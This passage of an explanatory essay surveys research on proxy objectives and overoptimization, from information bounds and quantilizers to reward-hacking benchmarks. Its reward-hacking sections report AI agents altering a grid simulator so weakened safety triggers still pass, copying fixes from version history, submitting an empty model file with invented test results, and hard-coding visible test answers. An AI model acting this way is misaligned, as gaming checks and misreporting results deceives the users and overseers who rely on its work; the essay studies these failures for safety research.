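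Their main theorem bounds from below the information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about true utility to reach the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))].

Here q is the average performance of the agent with the unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that performance. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent would bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The attainability p is the highest of these averages. The square bracket roughly reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the proxy must also identify enough alternatives.

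If T is 0.5 and q is 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is small by the standards of AI training. But Marklund and his co-authors suggest that specifying one complete future for a coding agent, including every prompt and log entry, might take terabytes, and that a proxy might need millions or billions of them. If identifying one safe outcome took a terabyte, the same p and T would require about half a billion terabytes.

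The theorem assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the others. This assumption excludes the regularity that both Berge's theorem and machine learning rely on. To allow some generalization, Marklund and his co-authors add a version that groups outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same value, and the values of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p now refers to attaining any outcome in a cell.

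They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, the agent can bring about either every outcome in a cell or none of them, and p stays as small as before. This is doubtful for broad cells. An exact sequence of a million log entries will almost never occur, but some sequence in which the electricity stays on occurs nearly every day. If p for the best cell were one half, the bound in the example would fall below five bits. The bound would then no longer prove that the required amount of information is enormous, though it wouldn't show that so little is enough.

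In their electricity grid example, a utility company rewards a coding agent for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the agent loosens the triggers and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A less competent agent could not get such changes accepted. The company could patch the objective after noticing this failure, but it could not list every similar failure in advance.

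Marklund and his co-authors also prove that even a poor proxy can be useful to a constrained agent. They start from the policies that look best without any information and add a KL penalty for moving away from them. If some of these policies might be better than others, then for any positive amount of information, some proxy optimized at some strength improves on the uninformed starting point. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". It does not apply to every proxy, and it does not specify the right strength or the size of the improvement. The catastrophe result is also limited, since it covers only agents that fully optimize a fixed objective, which they acknowledge current systems do not explicitly do after deployment.

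### Overoptimization curves and capability thresholds

The rise and fall of true utility also appears in trained systems. In 2022, Gao and his co-authors used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, as an inexpensive measure of true utility. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimized language models against these smaller models. The scores given by the smaller models kept rising, while the score given by the large model rose and then fell.

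Gao and his co-authors measured the distance d from the starting policy as the square root of the KL divergence, and set the starting policy's score to zero. For best-of-N sampling, the true score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. They chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the true score followed d(α − β log d), which falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Independent normal errors could not produce such a decline, so they attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart.

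Some of their results are encouraging. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked and began to decline at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. But they compared only two sizes, and the language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Larger reward models are also not reliably more robust. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one of them written to exploit weaknesses in the scoring. The models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs on average, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones.

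Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found more abrupt changes. They trained agents of different sizes on nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, diabetes treatment and a video game. With five of the proxies, true reward fell as the agents grew, and in four of these cases it dropped suddenly at some size. In one traffic simulation, the true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left the car's passengers stuck there.

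The type of error mattered in these experiments. Four proxies included the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights. Larger networks lowered true reward for only one of these, though longer training lowered it for a second. The other five proxies replaced a consideration, left one out or measured it in too few places, and larger networks lowered true reward for four of them. These results fit Grace's view that wrong weights are less dangerous than missing components, but nine cases are too few to confirm it.

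More capability helped in the remaining case in that second group, the video game. Pan and his co-authors rewarded a pilot for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints.

Later experiments suggest that one reason for sudden shifts is that a flaw does no harm until a system can find and use it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the answers to a word game in a computer's files. Two models read the answers in every game when the file was easy to find, and in none when it was slightly harder to find. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited its evaluator at a rate of 0.08 and showed little ability to predict what the evaluator would accept. An 8-billion-parameter model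 from the Llama 3 family was the best at predicting this of all the models compared, but it exploited the evaluator less often than similar models did. The ability to exploit a flaw may therefore be necessary for exploitation to occur, but not sufficient.

### Reward hacking in recent models

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), Luo, Luu and colleagues looked for it in 3,810 successful attempts by AI agents. They counted a violation only if the record showed a deliberate exploit that affected the grade. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair real software.

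| Model | Developer | Passed tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 49 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 49 | 73% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96 | 0% |

In most violations, the model used the software's version history, which contained the correct repair. The flaw had been there from the start, but older models seldom exploited it. GPT-5.6 Sol committed violations on 70 tasks where GPT-5.1 had not, while the reverse was true of only one task.

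The later fall shows that hacking does not have to increase with capability. Part of the fall comes from a change in which tasks are compared, since a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it instead. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had exploited 12 of those 13. On the 36 tasks that both passed, the hacking rate still fell from 67 to 11 percent. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment, because access to the version history and the internet may have differed between the runs.

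How often a model hacks a task can depend as much on the opportunities in the task as on the model. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4 percent of its attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7 percent on another. METR suggested that the difference might arise because o3 could see the scoring function in the first set. In Luo and colleagues' own tests, a repair blocked access to the version history for one task, but a readable copy of the protected material remained elsewhere, and a model found it in one of seven new attempts.

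Training also affects how often models exploit flaws in their objectives. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 somewhat older models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and found that they took the shortcuts between 0 and 13.9 percent of the time. Two of them were DeepSeek models that shared an architecture and initial training. The one then trained mainly on worked examples took shortcuts 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 13.9 percent for the one trained by reinforcement learning. In one task, the latter had to build and test a statistical model. It noticed that the checker never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty file with invented test results. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a good record on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones.

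*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between proxy and goal by asking agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a simple file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden pass rates was smaller for models with higher scores on a general knowledge test, so in this case more capable models served the true goal better. Some of the gap may reflect poor engineering instead of deliberate exploitation, but in both cases the user gets a program that works worse than its visible test results suggest.

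Larger programs tended to have larger gaps, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. One agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew as agents made more attempts.

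## Generated faces: typical examples and extreme ones

Both sides of the fragility debate have argued over image generators. Grace introduced them as evidence that learned values would not have missing parts. She argues that, by the reasoning of *Value is Fragile*, one could call human faces fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. Yet programs that learn to produce faces from photographs almost never omit the nose. She found almost no obviously malformed faces on thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that displays artificial faces, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. She thinks an AI that learned her values as well as it learns faces could plausibly carry them out better than she does.

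The generated faces have noses because of how the site's model, a generative adversarial network (GAN), is trained. A GAN has two neural networks: a *generator* that turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a *discriminator* that learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. If the generator left out noses, the discriminator would soon learn to reject noseless faces, and training would push the generator to put the noses back. This works without anyone having to remember and list every part of a face. A similar process could protect any part of human values that shows up regularly in the training examples, perhaps including boredom. It could not protect a part that the examples never reveal, just as a generator trained only on portraits would not learn what the back of a head looks like.

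### The most facelike image

Nate Soares replied that the test should be whether the image that a system rates as most facelike looks human. Grace's faces are typical outputs, but an AI that optimized its learned values would search for the outcome with the highest score.

Other participants in the online discussion disagreed about whether this test was fair. Grace's defenders pointed out that a generator draws random numbers and turns them into an image that resembles its training photographs, rather than searching for the most facelike image. One of them suggested that the nearest equivalent to Soares's test is to give the generator its most probable input, with all the random numbers set to zero. This produces a normal face.

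Soares's defenders answered that this is the wrong extreme. Someone who wants to write an excellent essay needs to be able to tell which essay is best, not which is most typical. An agent likewise uses its values to compare options and pick the one that scores highest. Its values therefore have to stay accurate while it searches for high scores, which is much harder than being accurate about typical examples.

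One participant asked why an AI would search for high scores at all, since a planning system trained like a face generator should make similar kinds of mistakes. Someone replied that reinforcement learning often uses one network to choose actions and a second to score them, rather like a generator and a discriminator. If people stop supplying labels, the second network stops improving, and the first can learn to exploit the errors that remain.

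The two sides were discussing different functions. A generator turns random numbers into images, while a utility function turns outcomes into scores. The faces are good evidence that a network can learn the first kind of function without dropping a component, but they provide little evidence about whether a learned score stays accurate for the outcomes that a search would find.

### A bound for sampling

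The advantage of sampling has a simple mathematical form. Let P be the distribution of outcomes that developers want a system to imitate, and let Q be the distribution it learns. The *total variation distance* d between them is the share of probability one would have to move to turn P into Q. If the true utility U has a highest value M and a lowest value m, then

|expected U under P − expected U under Q| ≤ d × (M − m).

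In the worst case, all the probability that moves goes from the best outcome to the worst, and each unit of it lowers expected utility by M − m.

Suppose a face generator matches the distribution of real faces except that it produces green goo once in 1,000 images. Then d is 0.001. If U runs from 0 to 1, sampling from the generator lowers expected utility by at most 0.001, however bad the goo is. This bound holds without a limit on the uniform error of any score, because sampling does not select for errors.

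No such guarantee holds for an agent that picks the highest-scoring outcome. Suppose P gives 1,000 good plans a probability of 0.001 each. Q gives each of them 0.000999 and puts the remaining 0.001 on a disastrous plan. The distance between P and Q is again 0.001, and an agent that samples from Q will choose the disastrous plan about once in 1,000 tries. But Q gives that plan the highest probability, so an agent that uses Q's probabilities as its score will choose it every time.

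The sampling bound is weaker than it looks when the stakes are high. If the worst future is worth −99 and the best is worth 1, as in the earlier example of a future full of suffering, a distance of 0.001 allows an expected loss of 0.1. The risk also grows with repetition, so a system that makes 1,000 independent draws, each with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, has a 63 percent chance of at least one. Some plans can't be undone, whereas a visitor who sees a malformed face can reload the page.

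The bound also compares Q with P, not with the best reachable outcome. If P describes what people ordinarily do, a good imitation of P gives roughly ordinary human results. Imitating P may be much safer than maximizing a flawed objective, but it doesn't establish the optimist's claim that the outcome would be nearly the best available.

### Searching for high classifier scores

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran a version of Soares's test years before he proposed it, using digits and everyday objects instead of faces. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, they searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. Their method imitated evolution by repeatedly making random changes to images and keeping those that raised the classifier's confidence in some label.

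One classifier recognized handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94 percent. Within 200 rounds, the search produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the classifier labeled as digits with a median confidence of 99.99 percent. A second classifier, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, was harder to fool with random-looking static, for which its median confidence was 21.6 percent. When the search used regular patterns, the median rose to 88.1 percent, similar to the classifier's confidence for real photographs.

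Many of these patterns contained fragments of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined the orange of a starfish with the blue of water. Some patterns repeated the same fragment many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and his co-authors suggest that the networks had learned local features of objects better than their overall structure. If so, a classifier can leave out something as important as the arrangement of an object's parts and still do well on photographs, where the parts are nearly always arranged correctly. Grace doubts that learning would produce this kind of omission.

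They also tried to repair the classifiers by labelling the misleading images as fakes and retraining. With digits, each new classifier was as easy to fool as the last, even after 15 rounds. With photographs, a single round reduced the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. When an image had to fool three different networks at once, the search still found images with an average confidence of at least 90 percent for 231 of the 1,000 categories.

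Later classifiers did much better after adversarial training. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on images altered by the small changes that most damaged its accuracy. They then adjusted blurry random images to raise the classifier's score for a chosen category. The results were recognizable animals and objects, even though the classifier had not been trained to generate images. This is the best evidence for Grace's view under Soares's own test, because the images were adjusted specifically to get a high score.

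The search, however, could move only a limited distance from its starting image, which it drew from a distribution fitted to real pictures of the category. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the highest-scoring possible image would look like. Making the classifier robust also made it less accurate, and it labelled only 45 percent of photographs correctly.

One standard measure of image quality uses a separate classifier to judge whether generated images are varied and easy to label. The new method scored 259 on this measure, ahead of the 233 achieved by BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. A second measure compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. BigGAN scored 7.4 on it and the new method scored 36.0. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to produce confident labels from other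 classifiers too. Optimizing the images for one classifier had inflated their score from another, so the separate classifier did not provide an independent check.

A robust classifier can also steer a generator towards a chosen category, as in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022). According to the paper, raising a robust classifier's score adds features that people recognize, while raising an ordinary classifier's score makes imperceptible, meaningless changes.

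### The most probable output

Nguyen and his co-authors thought generative models might be harder to fool. A classifier estimates how likely a label is for a given image, but a generative model can also estimate how likely the image itself is, so it could reject strange images as improbable. Generative models at the time were too limited to test this. More recent work suggests that this check helps only up to a point, because the images with the highest probability under a model can also be strange.

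This can happen even if the model is perfect. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody would ever see it. Ordinary sequences have about 600 heads. Each one is far less probable than the all-heads sequence, but there are vastly more of them.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the equivalent of the all-heads sequence in diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They altered the procedure to favour images with a high probability density. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on how much noise remained when the altered procedure took over. The training data contained no cartoons. In one test, they compared these images with 512 ordinary samples at each noise level,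 and none of the samples had a higher density.

Blurring photographs of faces always increased their density, and stronger blurring increased it more. Across 1,344 sharp and blurred faces, density had a 97 percent correlation with how little information the image contained, as measured by compressed file size. Karczewski and his co-authors conclude that a good image generator should avoid regions of very high as well as very low density. Their method finds the exact point of highest density only in a simple special case, so images with even higher density may exist.

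A GAN produces an ordinary face when all its inputs are zero, which is consistent with these results because the most probable input need not produce the most probable output. For example, if z has a standard normal distribution and x = e^z, the most probable z is 0, which gives x = 1, but the density of x is highest at about 0.37. "The most probable face" can therefore mean either the face produced by the most probable input or the most probable face among the outputs. Neither is the image that a score rates as most facelike.

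Machine translation offers a cleaner experiment because researchers could find the true maximum. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. There are too many to list, so translation programs normally keep a few promising partial translations and extend them word by word. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised a slower method that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. They applied it to 2,169 sentences and measured quality with BLEU, which gives higher scores to translations that overlap more with human ones.

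| Search method | Misses the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate at a time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Ten candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Searching a little more improved the translations, but a perfect search made them far worse. A larger model that translated better under ordinary search still assigned the highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8 percent of sentences. A later study, *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021), also describes the empty translation as commonly the most probable.

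This can happen because the probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its words. If a good translation has 20 words with a probability of 0.7 each, its probability is about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 would be more probable, even though sampling from the model would produce it just once in 1,000 attempts. The effect should be strongest for long sentences, and the most probable translation was empty for nearly all sentences of more than 40 words or word fragments.

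Stahlberg and Byrne then tried to correct the objective. When they forbade translations shorter than a quarter of the original sentence, the search mostly produced ones just over that limit. Dividing each score by the translation's length worked better. On a subset of the sentences, it raised the BLEU score of exact search from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary search. When they gave exact search the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9, higher than ordinary search. Thorough search can therefore produce good translations, but it needs a score without serious flaws. The researchers could see this flaw at once because an empty output is obviously not a translation.

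The experiment is limited because probability was never meant to measure quality, so the failure may not apply to a system that has learned what people value. But translation programs did use probability to measure quality, and they worked well for years partly because they were bad at finding the most probable translations.

### Image generators trained for high rewards

Developers now routinely take a generator that samples well and use reinforcement learning to raise its score under a learned reward, such as a prediction of which images people will prefer. Grace's defenders said face generators are not optimized this way, so the resulting system combines both sides' examples.

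The usual result is a milder version of what Soares expected. *GARDO* (2025) describes generators that learned to produce legible text in images, as judged by text-recognition software, while the quality of the images fell. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports the same pattern more generally: rewards rise while people judge the images to be worse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that images with visible defects can get high scores from many reward models, so combining several rewards only partly solves the problem.

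The defects resemble those that Nguyen and his co-authors found in 2014. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists repeated structures, exaggerated local patterns and a loss of variety. *PAST* (2026) adds distorted shapes and missing detail. It describes the problem as unresolved, although its method of rewarding intermediate steps reduced the problem significantly.

Developers can limit the damage by stopping early or penalizing departures from the original generator. But *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport* points out that early stopping does not fix the flaws in the reward, and according to *GARDO*, the penalty slows learning because it ties the new generator to an original that was not very good. That weakness also helps to explain why developers optimize at all, since they want images that are better than typical ones and cannot get them by sampling from the original distribution.

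### Sampling good plans

Grace's defenders also replied that planning, like image generation, could work by sampling. A future system might learn a distribution of realistic plans and combine it with a score that steers it towards good ones, much as an image generator combines a model of realistic images with a measure of how well each image fits a written request. The system would then draw from the distribution of good plans without searching for the highest-scoring one.

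Steering brings back some of the old problem. Suppose again that one plan in 1,000 is disastrous but gets a top score. A system that samples from all plans picks a disastrous one 0.1 percent of the time. That rises to 1 percent if it samples only from the top tenth by score, 10 percent for the top hundredth, and 100 percent for the top thousandth. Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of options, are built around this trade-off between higher scores and greater risk.

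One defender acknowledged that giving the score more weight in such planning systems produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. A critic replied that the method's safety comes from staying close to typical plans, and that most good futures would seem strange by present standards. He predicted that if a generator were trained on every kind of image except faces and a classifier then steered it towards faces, it would produce nightmarish ones or none at all. A planner that had to achieve something unprecedented would be in a similar position.

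The case for sampling is strongest if people are content with roughly human performance. The essay *imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that systems trained to imitate people pose little risk of human extinction, unlike long-term planners trained to be as competent as possible. It recommends that regulators restrict the planners without heavily burdening the imitators. Thaman's results for two DeepSeek models also favor imitation, since the model trained mainly on worked examples took far fewer shortcuts. But developers who want better-than-human performance have a reason to choose the riskier method.

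Faces are also unusually easy to judge. Anyone can see that a nose is missing, so developers find such failures quickly and train them away. People cannot tell at a glance whether a plan for an economy or a power grid will turn out well, and they will approve some plans that turn out badly. A system that imitates approved plans would repeat these mistakes about as often as people make them. A system that searches for plans people will approve would favour a bad plan whenever it looks better than a good one.

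## Limiting optimization and correcting errors

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise between imitating people and maximizing a score. This compromise restores a guarantee even when only the average error is small.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer chooses in four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution P over options that people already trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
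2. Rank the options by their proxy score V.
3. Keep the highest-scoring options that together make up a fraction q of the base probability.
4. Draw one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability.

If q is 1, the agent imitates P. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent behaves more like a maximizer that can choose only options with nonzero probability under P.

Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to add up to one multiplies the probability of each remaining option by at most 1/q. So if Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks option a, then Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

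Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a).

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the base distribution, even if nobody knows what the cost is or which options carry it. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most ten times that of relying on P when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01.

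The cost can be the amount by which V overrates an option. If V overrates options by k on average under P, it overrates the quantilizer's choices by at most k/q on average. The expected true utility of those choices is then at least their expected score under V minus k/q.

In the spike example, where V overrates the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes, a maximizer picks the worst outcome and gets a true utility of 0. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution and q = 0.05 picks from the spike at most 0.001/0.05, or 2 percent, of the time. Its other choices come from about the top twentieth of the range, where true utility averages about 0.975, so its expected true utility is at least about 0.95 even if every choice in the spike is worth nothing.

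The actual result is better, because only the tip of the spike scores high enough to make the cut.

| Fraction kept (q) | Guaranteed limit on choices in the spike | Actual share in the spike | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1.1% | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

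The guarantee becomes useless at q = 0.001, well before true utility falls. But someone who doesn't know the shape of the spike can't tell how much further they can safely optimize.

Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score under the same limit on costs. Since the whole cost might fall on a single option, no option's probability can safely exceed P(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap by giving the top-scoring options as much probability as it allows. Greater accuracy also allows stronger optimization, because halving k lets the designer halve q without raising the limit on the error.

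A penalty for departing from P doesn't necessarily give this protection, as the results on heavy-tailed errors showed. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out a related problem: an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour usually settles on one action. If actions vary continuously, any single action has zero probability under P, so it could do unlimited hidden harm without affecting the average harm under P.

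### The price of a trusted base

The cap on probabilities limits brilliant plans as well as disastrous ones. If a person would think of a certain cancer treatment once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will propose it at most once in ten million. MIRI acknowledges that the method reduces both the benefits and the risks of very capable AI. Like imitation, quantilization therefore offers only limited support for the optimist's claim.

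The base distribution must also be safe enough, because keeping only the top scorers multiplies the share of any disasters that the proxy overrates, as in the earlier example of sampling plans. But a very predictable base leaves little room for improvement. If a person would take the same action 99.9 percent of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 must still take it at least 90 percent of the time.

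Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. Suppose an AI decides 20 times whether to buy or sell a share, and the base distribution makes each choice equally likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that treats each decision separately can always take the option with the higher score. It then always follows the same sequence, which the base distribution would produce only about once in a million tries. If that sequence as a whole were harmful, the expected harm could be about a million times that of the base distribution, rather than at most double. Quantilizing over whole sequences restores the factor of two, but the AI would then choose at random from about half a million sequences, so it would gain much less from its proxy.

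The theorem also limits only costs, while ordinary behaviour may have hidden benefits that offset them. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden cost of 100. If the proxy scores the costly actions slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only those. The average cost doubles from 50 to 100, as the theorem allows, and the offsetting benefits disappear.

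Carey proves that if actions can be better or worse than their scores without limit, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. If hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits do not, either imitation or full maximization gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer in between. Quantilizers have the best guarantee when an action can be much worse than its score but not much better. That assumption may be reasonable for a narrow task, but it is harder to defend for actions that affect the long-run future, where ordinary choices can have large unforeseen benefits or harms.

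Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed proxies. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, so an agent trained to maximize that reward leaned over and fell. The quantilizers imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores, and in all three games they earned more true reward than the maximizers. But only the strictest quantilizer in the robot game did substantially better than imitation of all the demonstrations. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theorem applied. The networks only approximated true quantilizers, so the results are better evidence about the difficulty of using the method than about the theorem.

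### Stopping before true reward falls

A developer can also limit optimization by ending training early. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from a geometric model in which each policy is a point in a solid with flat faces and each reward function is a direction.

Training moves the policy in the direction that raises proxy reward fastest. Inside the solid, this is the proxy's own direction, and true reward rises as long as its direction is less than 90 degrees from the proxy's. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face in whichever direction still raises proxy reward. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, true reward starts to fall.

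Suppose the true reward points north and the proxy points 40 degrees east of north. The policy moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches a wall, then slides along it at a bearing of 100 degrees, slightly south of east. Each unit of distance along the wall adds 0.5 to the proxy reward but subtracts 0.17 from the true reward.

The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, it gains proxy reward at cos φ times the fastest possible rate. The true reward's direction is at most φ + θ from the path, so true reward is certain to rise while φ + θ is below 90 degrees, or equivalently while cos φ is greater than sin θ. The developer should therefore stop training when the rate of proxy gain falls below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. In the example, sin 40° is 0.64 and the rate along the wall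 is 0.5 times the fastest possible, so training should stop at the wall.

Karwowski and colleagues show that under steepest ascent, the rate of gain falls each time the policy changes direction, so continuing past the stopping point would not become safer later.

Under ordinary optimization, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of about 30,400 simulated cases. Early stopping prevented the fall in every case, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The losses are this large because the rule has to prevent a fall for every possible true reward within θ of the proxy. If the true reward in the example had pointed 80 degrees east of north, which is also within 40 degrees of the proxy, sliding along the wall would have increased it by 0.94 per unit of distance. The losses were usually smaller when θ was small.

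The protection also depends on knowing the angle θ. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping may do no better than ordinary optimization in the worst case if the true angle is larger than the developer assumed. They suggest estimating the angle from the training process or from expensive expert judgements, but this again raises the problem of measuring how far a proxy is from a true utility that nobody can write down.

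Early stopping can choose only among the policies that training passes through. Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective for finding the policy with the best worst-case reward among all policies. The objective is the proxy reward minus a penalty on the part of a policy that is perpendicular to the proxy's direction, and the penalty grows with tan θ.

### Hedging across many possible utilities

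Stuart Armstrong prefers to handle uncertainty about values by giving each plausible utility function a probability and maximizing the weighted average, rather than by preparing for the worst possible true reward. In one of his examples, people tell a robot not to run over babies. A robot that takes this as its whole objective will drive through vases instead, but one that treats it as an example of what people care about will also go around unfamiliar objects when the detour is small.

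The earlier budget shows how much hedging can help. Suppose the true weights on joy, satisfaction and discovery are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and utility is logarithmic. An AI assigns a 90 percent chance to discovery having no value and a 10 percent chance to the true weights. If it acts only on the more likely view, it spends nothing on discovery, and the loss is infinite. If it maximizes expected utility across both views, it spends 2 percent of the budget on discovery, and the loss is equivalent to a 26 percent cut in the budget. If discovery turned out to be worthless, hedging would waste only that 2 percent.

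This works because the utility functions have diminishing returns. With linear utilities, the AI would still put the whole budget into joy. Armstrong therefore says that the learning process must include any diminishing returns in the true utility. The candidates must also be on comparable scales and include the true utility, and the learning process must not be biased against it. He thinks this bias is the hardest problem to avoid, because the true utility is probably complicated and learning methods tend to favour simple functions.

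In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong compares maximizing the average score across candidate objectives with maximizing the lowest score under any of them. The second approach ignores how likely each candidate is and how much the scores under the others could rise, although it sounds safer. If the score under one candidate is already very low, the agent might sacrifice almost all the value under the others for a tiny chance of raising that score. Armstrong argues that any good reason for extra caution can go into the average instead, as a larger penalty for the feared outcome.

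He distinguishes three kinds of variables: those that can make up for one another, those that are necessary for any value (such as the existence of conscious minds), and those that become disastrous below some level. An AI can somewhat misjudge the importance of many variables without much harm, but leaving one out, or treating a necessary one as replaceable, can still ruin the result. If an AI's candidate objectives refer only to economic output and human survival, no average of them will give any weight to happiness.

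Abram Demski objects in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that an average of slightly wrong utility functions is usually just another slightly wrong function. Suppose an AI has ten equally likely candidate functions, one of them correct. Plan A scores 0.85 under all ten, while plan B scores 1 under the nine wrong ones and 0 under the correct one. Plan B has the higher average, 0.90, so the AI chooses it and gets a true utility of 0, even though the correct function was among its candidates.

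Armstrong replied that the true utility probably falls steeply when something essential is lost. If plan B scored −10 under the correct candidate, its average would be −0.1, and the AI would choose plan A. So the steep fall that makes errors dangerous for a simple maximizer can protect one that hedges. But this depends on how the AI puts the candidates on a common scale. If it rescales the correct one so that −10 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1, plan A averages about 0.86 and plan B again averages 0.90, so the AI would choose plan B.

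Demski also doubts that any representation of uncertainty short of perfect accuracy could justify unlimited optimization. He finds quantilizers appealing because they allow more optimization only as the proxy becomes more accurate. He grants that candidate objectives learned from the same data will tend to agree, which would make it harder to satisfy nearly all of them while badly failing the true one. But he doesn't think this is quite enough.

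### Competition

A developer who limits optimization accepts a lower proxy score. In the spike example, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 gets an average proxy score of about 0.975, while a maximizer gets 1.01. A customer who can see only these scores will prefer the maximizer, though its true utility is 0. A company that stops training early could lose business in the same way, especially if the harm from its rivals' systems appears late or falls on people other than their customers.

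If customers can see the damage, competition may favour restraint. Otherwise, safe limits on optimization will probably need regulation or an agreement between developers as well as a theorem. Limiting optimization also gives up gains when the proxy is good, as the lost rewards in the early-stopping experiments show. Companies will therefore disagree about where to set the limit even if all of them want to avoid harm.

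### Correction and the growth of AI influence

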